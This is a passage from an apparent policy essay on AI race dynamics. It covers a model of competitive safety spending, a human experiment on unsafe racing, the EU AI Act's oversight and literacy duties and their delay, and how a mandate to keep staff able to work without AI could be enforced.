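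A third model has a more hopeful result. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies one AI provider that sells to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. An agency loses money or reputation when its chatbot gives bad advice. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for more safety training, which makes mistakes rarer.

A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs, so it can win sales from the other agencies. Each agency ignores what its rivals lose, and all of them spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. For *m* firms selling products with substitutability γ (0 for unrelated products, 1 for identical ones), the amount of safety data each firm wants exceeds the industry's best level by a factor of

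((2 + γ(*m* − 2))/(2 − γ))^(1/(1 + β))

Here β describes how quickly extra data reduces accidents, and it is 1 if doubling the data halves them. With γ at 0.5, when there are two firms, each wants 15% more safety data than would be best for the industry. When there are five, each wants 53% more.

But if the total market stays the same size, each of the five firms wants to spend 17% less on safety than each of the two, because competition has cut their profits and smaller sales make safety less worthwhile. The provider may also spend too little, because its fees capture only part of the benefit to its customers. So competition can lower each firm's spending while still leading firms to spend more than the industry would choose.

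Tsoy excludes catastrophes and considers only mistakes that are frequent enough for a firm to bear their cost. Some failures that require fallback skill are that frequent. If a support team loses its AI every week and nobody can answer customers, the firm will lose business to rivals. If the AI fails once in ten years, the firm has much less to gain from staying ready. Tsoy's analysis of regulation also assumes perfect enforcement. Even then, a strict safety standard can cut profits so far that firms don't adopt AI or the provider leaves the market.

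### Players who fell behind

Modellers assume that people pursue their interests consistently. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a race for money. They analysed 338 participants, who were recruited online and matched in pairs. Each participant played a company that chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5. A race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine rounds.

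| Points earned per round | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player chooses Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The player who got further won 100 points, and players who tied split them. Each Unsafe choice raised a player's own risk of a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. Only players who won or tied faced that risk. The maximum risk, for a player who always chose Unsafe, was 10%, 60% or 90%.

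Skipping manual practice is similar in that each skipped session brings a small gain now but adds to a risk that may matter only at the end.

The data supported neither of the two predictions the researchers had registered in advance. Players did not choose Unsafe significantly less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

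The rules help explain this result, because they gave players a strong reason to seek a tiny lead. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays Safe. A player who also always plays Safe ties and earns 59 points. A player who plays Unsafe once wins by half a step. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, one Unsafe round in nine carries only a 10% risk, so that player's expected score is about 99 points.

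The title's claim about falling behind is the weaker of the main findings and comes from exploratory analysis of 2,888 choices. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, those who were further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe. The result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimates suggest the opposite, that players further ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

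The rival's last move was a better predictor. For a player who was level and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe (p = 0.002). This doesn't show that the rival's move caused the choice, since both players' choices depended on everything that had happened before.

If managers behave the same way, one firm's decision to drop practice could spread even to firms that are not losing. But managers would have to notice the decision before copying it, and unlike the players, they seldom see what their rivals have cut. Secrecy might slow the imitation, but it would also protect the first firm to drop practice.

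### The European Union's competence duties

The closest existing mandate is in the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024. Article 4, as adopted, requires organisations that provide or use AI to take measures to give their staff enough "AI literacy", the knowledge needed to use AI sensibly. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or lending, so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias (trusting a machine too much), and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

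None of these articles requires people to be able to do the work without AI. A bank could teach a loan officer how its scoring system works and let her overrule it, even if she had never assessed an application herself.

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, criticises the Act on these grounds. It applies Bainbridge's argument to people who check an AI's decisions. A lawyer who only reviews contracts drafted by AI, for example, may eventually stop noticing what is missing from them. The piece calls for organisations to provide regular practice without the system. It gives no measurements of how quickly reviewers lose that ability, but its reading of the law is sound, because Articles 4 and 14 largely assume that an overseer's skill will keep up with the machine.

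The high-risk duties, including those on oversight, were due to start applying in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for some systems, a delay of 16 months, according to the National Law Review. For others, mostly AI built into products that already had safety rules, it moved the start from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

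When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it said that the technical standards were late and that many governments had not yet named the authorities that would enforce the rules. Without the delay, companies would have had to comply before they knew in detail what the rules required. The Commission also proposed replacing companies' literacy duty with a duty on itself and national governments to encourage literacy, because it thought a single requirement for all companies was a burden, especially on smaller ones.

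As with the American simulator rule, the technical groundwork was not ready. But the Commission also presented the Omnibus as a way to make European firms more competitive, so pressure from rivals probably contributed to the delay. The oversight duties require less than the ability to do the work unaided, yet lawmakers postponed them before they had cost anyone much.

### How a competence mandate differs from testing or a pause

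| | Testing before release | Temporary pause | Competence mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the cost falls | With each new model | While the pause lasts | Every year |
| Effect of better AI on the cost | Tests may become harder to design | Each lost week may be worth more | Capped if set in hours, unlimited if set in tasks |
| Who mainly pays | Developers | Developers | Organisations that use AI |
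| When the benefit appears | Often soon, when a test finds a fault | While safety work catches up | When AI fails, perhaps years later |

A competence mandate is more likely to erode because it reduces output every year, and managers can cut the manual work in each annual budget. If people do 5% of working hours by hand and automation makes work ten times faster, the yearly loss is 4.5% of output. Over ten years, that adds up to about 23 weeks' work, compared with two weeks for a single two-week pause.

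The duty is harder to defend because its benefit comes late. A developer that finds a dangerous fault in testing can point to it as evidence that the test was worth the money, but a hospital that has kept its staff in practice has nothing similar to show until its computers fail.

Other differences make erosion less likely. Most of the cost falls on organisations that use AI, and many of them compete only locally. A hospital in Lyon whose nurses spend two hours a week working without AI won't lose many patients to one in Texas. AI developers also have less reason to oppose a competence mandate than a limit on training, because customers who spend 5% of their hours without AI will still use it for the other 95%. Skilled workers may support the mandate, as American pilots supported the flight-hour requirement.

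The mandate is most vulnerable to competition where firms sell the same service across borders and AI does most of the work. A software company that makes a 10% profit on its sales would lose almost half that profit if its output fell by 4.5% while its costs stayed the same. A rival in a country without the mandate could use that difference to cut prices, and customers could not easily tell that the rival's programmers were no longer able to fix the software by hand.

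A mandate on the labs' own researchers would also be fragile. It would cost a much smaller share of revenue than a long pause, but a lab will resent losing even a month if it believes that month might decide who wins a $100 billion prize.

### What enforcement would need

A regulator would first have to test people instead of reading training records. It could choose staff at random, turn off the AI without warning and give them a real fault to fix. This would take skilled examiners, who may be hard to find outside the industry. The World Economic Forum article describes that problem at the EU's AI Office, which has to draw much of its expertise from the companies it regulates.

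Fines may not be enough in a race. If a lab expects to gain $1.6 billion by ignoring the mandate and inspectors catch one offender in five, the fine has to exceed $8 billion to deter it. A regulator could instead refuse permission to release the lab's next model, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut down a nuclear plant. That would be quicker and might be a stronger deterrent.

A government can regulate some foreign rivals through its own market. The EU's AI Act covers foreign providers that sell AI in the EU and, in some cases, foreign companies whose AI output people use there. A competence mandate could similarly require foreign software firms to prove their staff's skill before they sell to hospitals or banks. An inspector can question a foreign ship's crew in port, but a software firm's programmers stay at home, so the importing country would have to send examiners abroad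 or trust certificates from a government that may want its own firms to win.

Inspection would be even harder between military rivals. A government that let foreign observers watch its forces work without AI would show an enemy which systems to attack. But a treaty may also be least necessary here, because a state whose forces can't operate without AI suffers much of the harm itself. The US Navy brought back celestial navigation because it was worried about jamming, without any agreement with China or Russia.

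Governments would most need an agreement on commercial services, where a country can win business by letting its firms skip the practice that keeps people able to take over from automation. Retaliating by skipping practice too makes as little sense for countries as it does for airlines. A country would do better to threaten to close its market to firms that fail the competence test, provided it buys enough from them for the loss to hurt.
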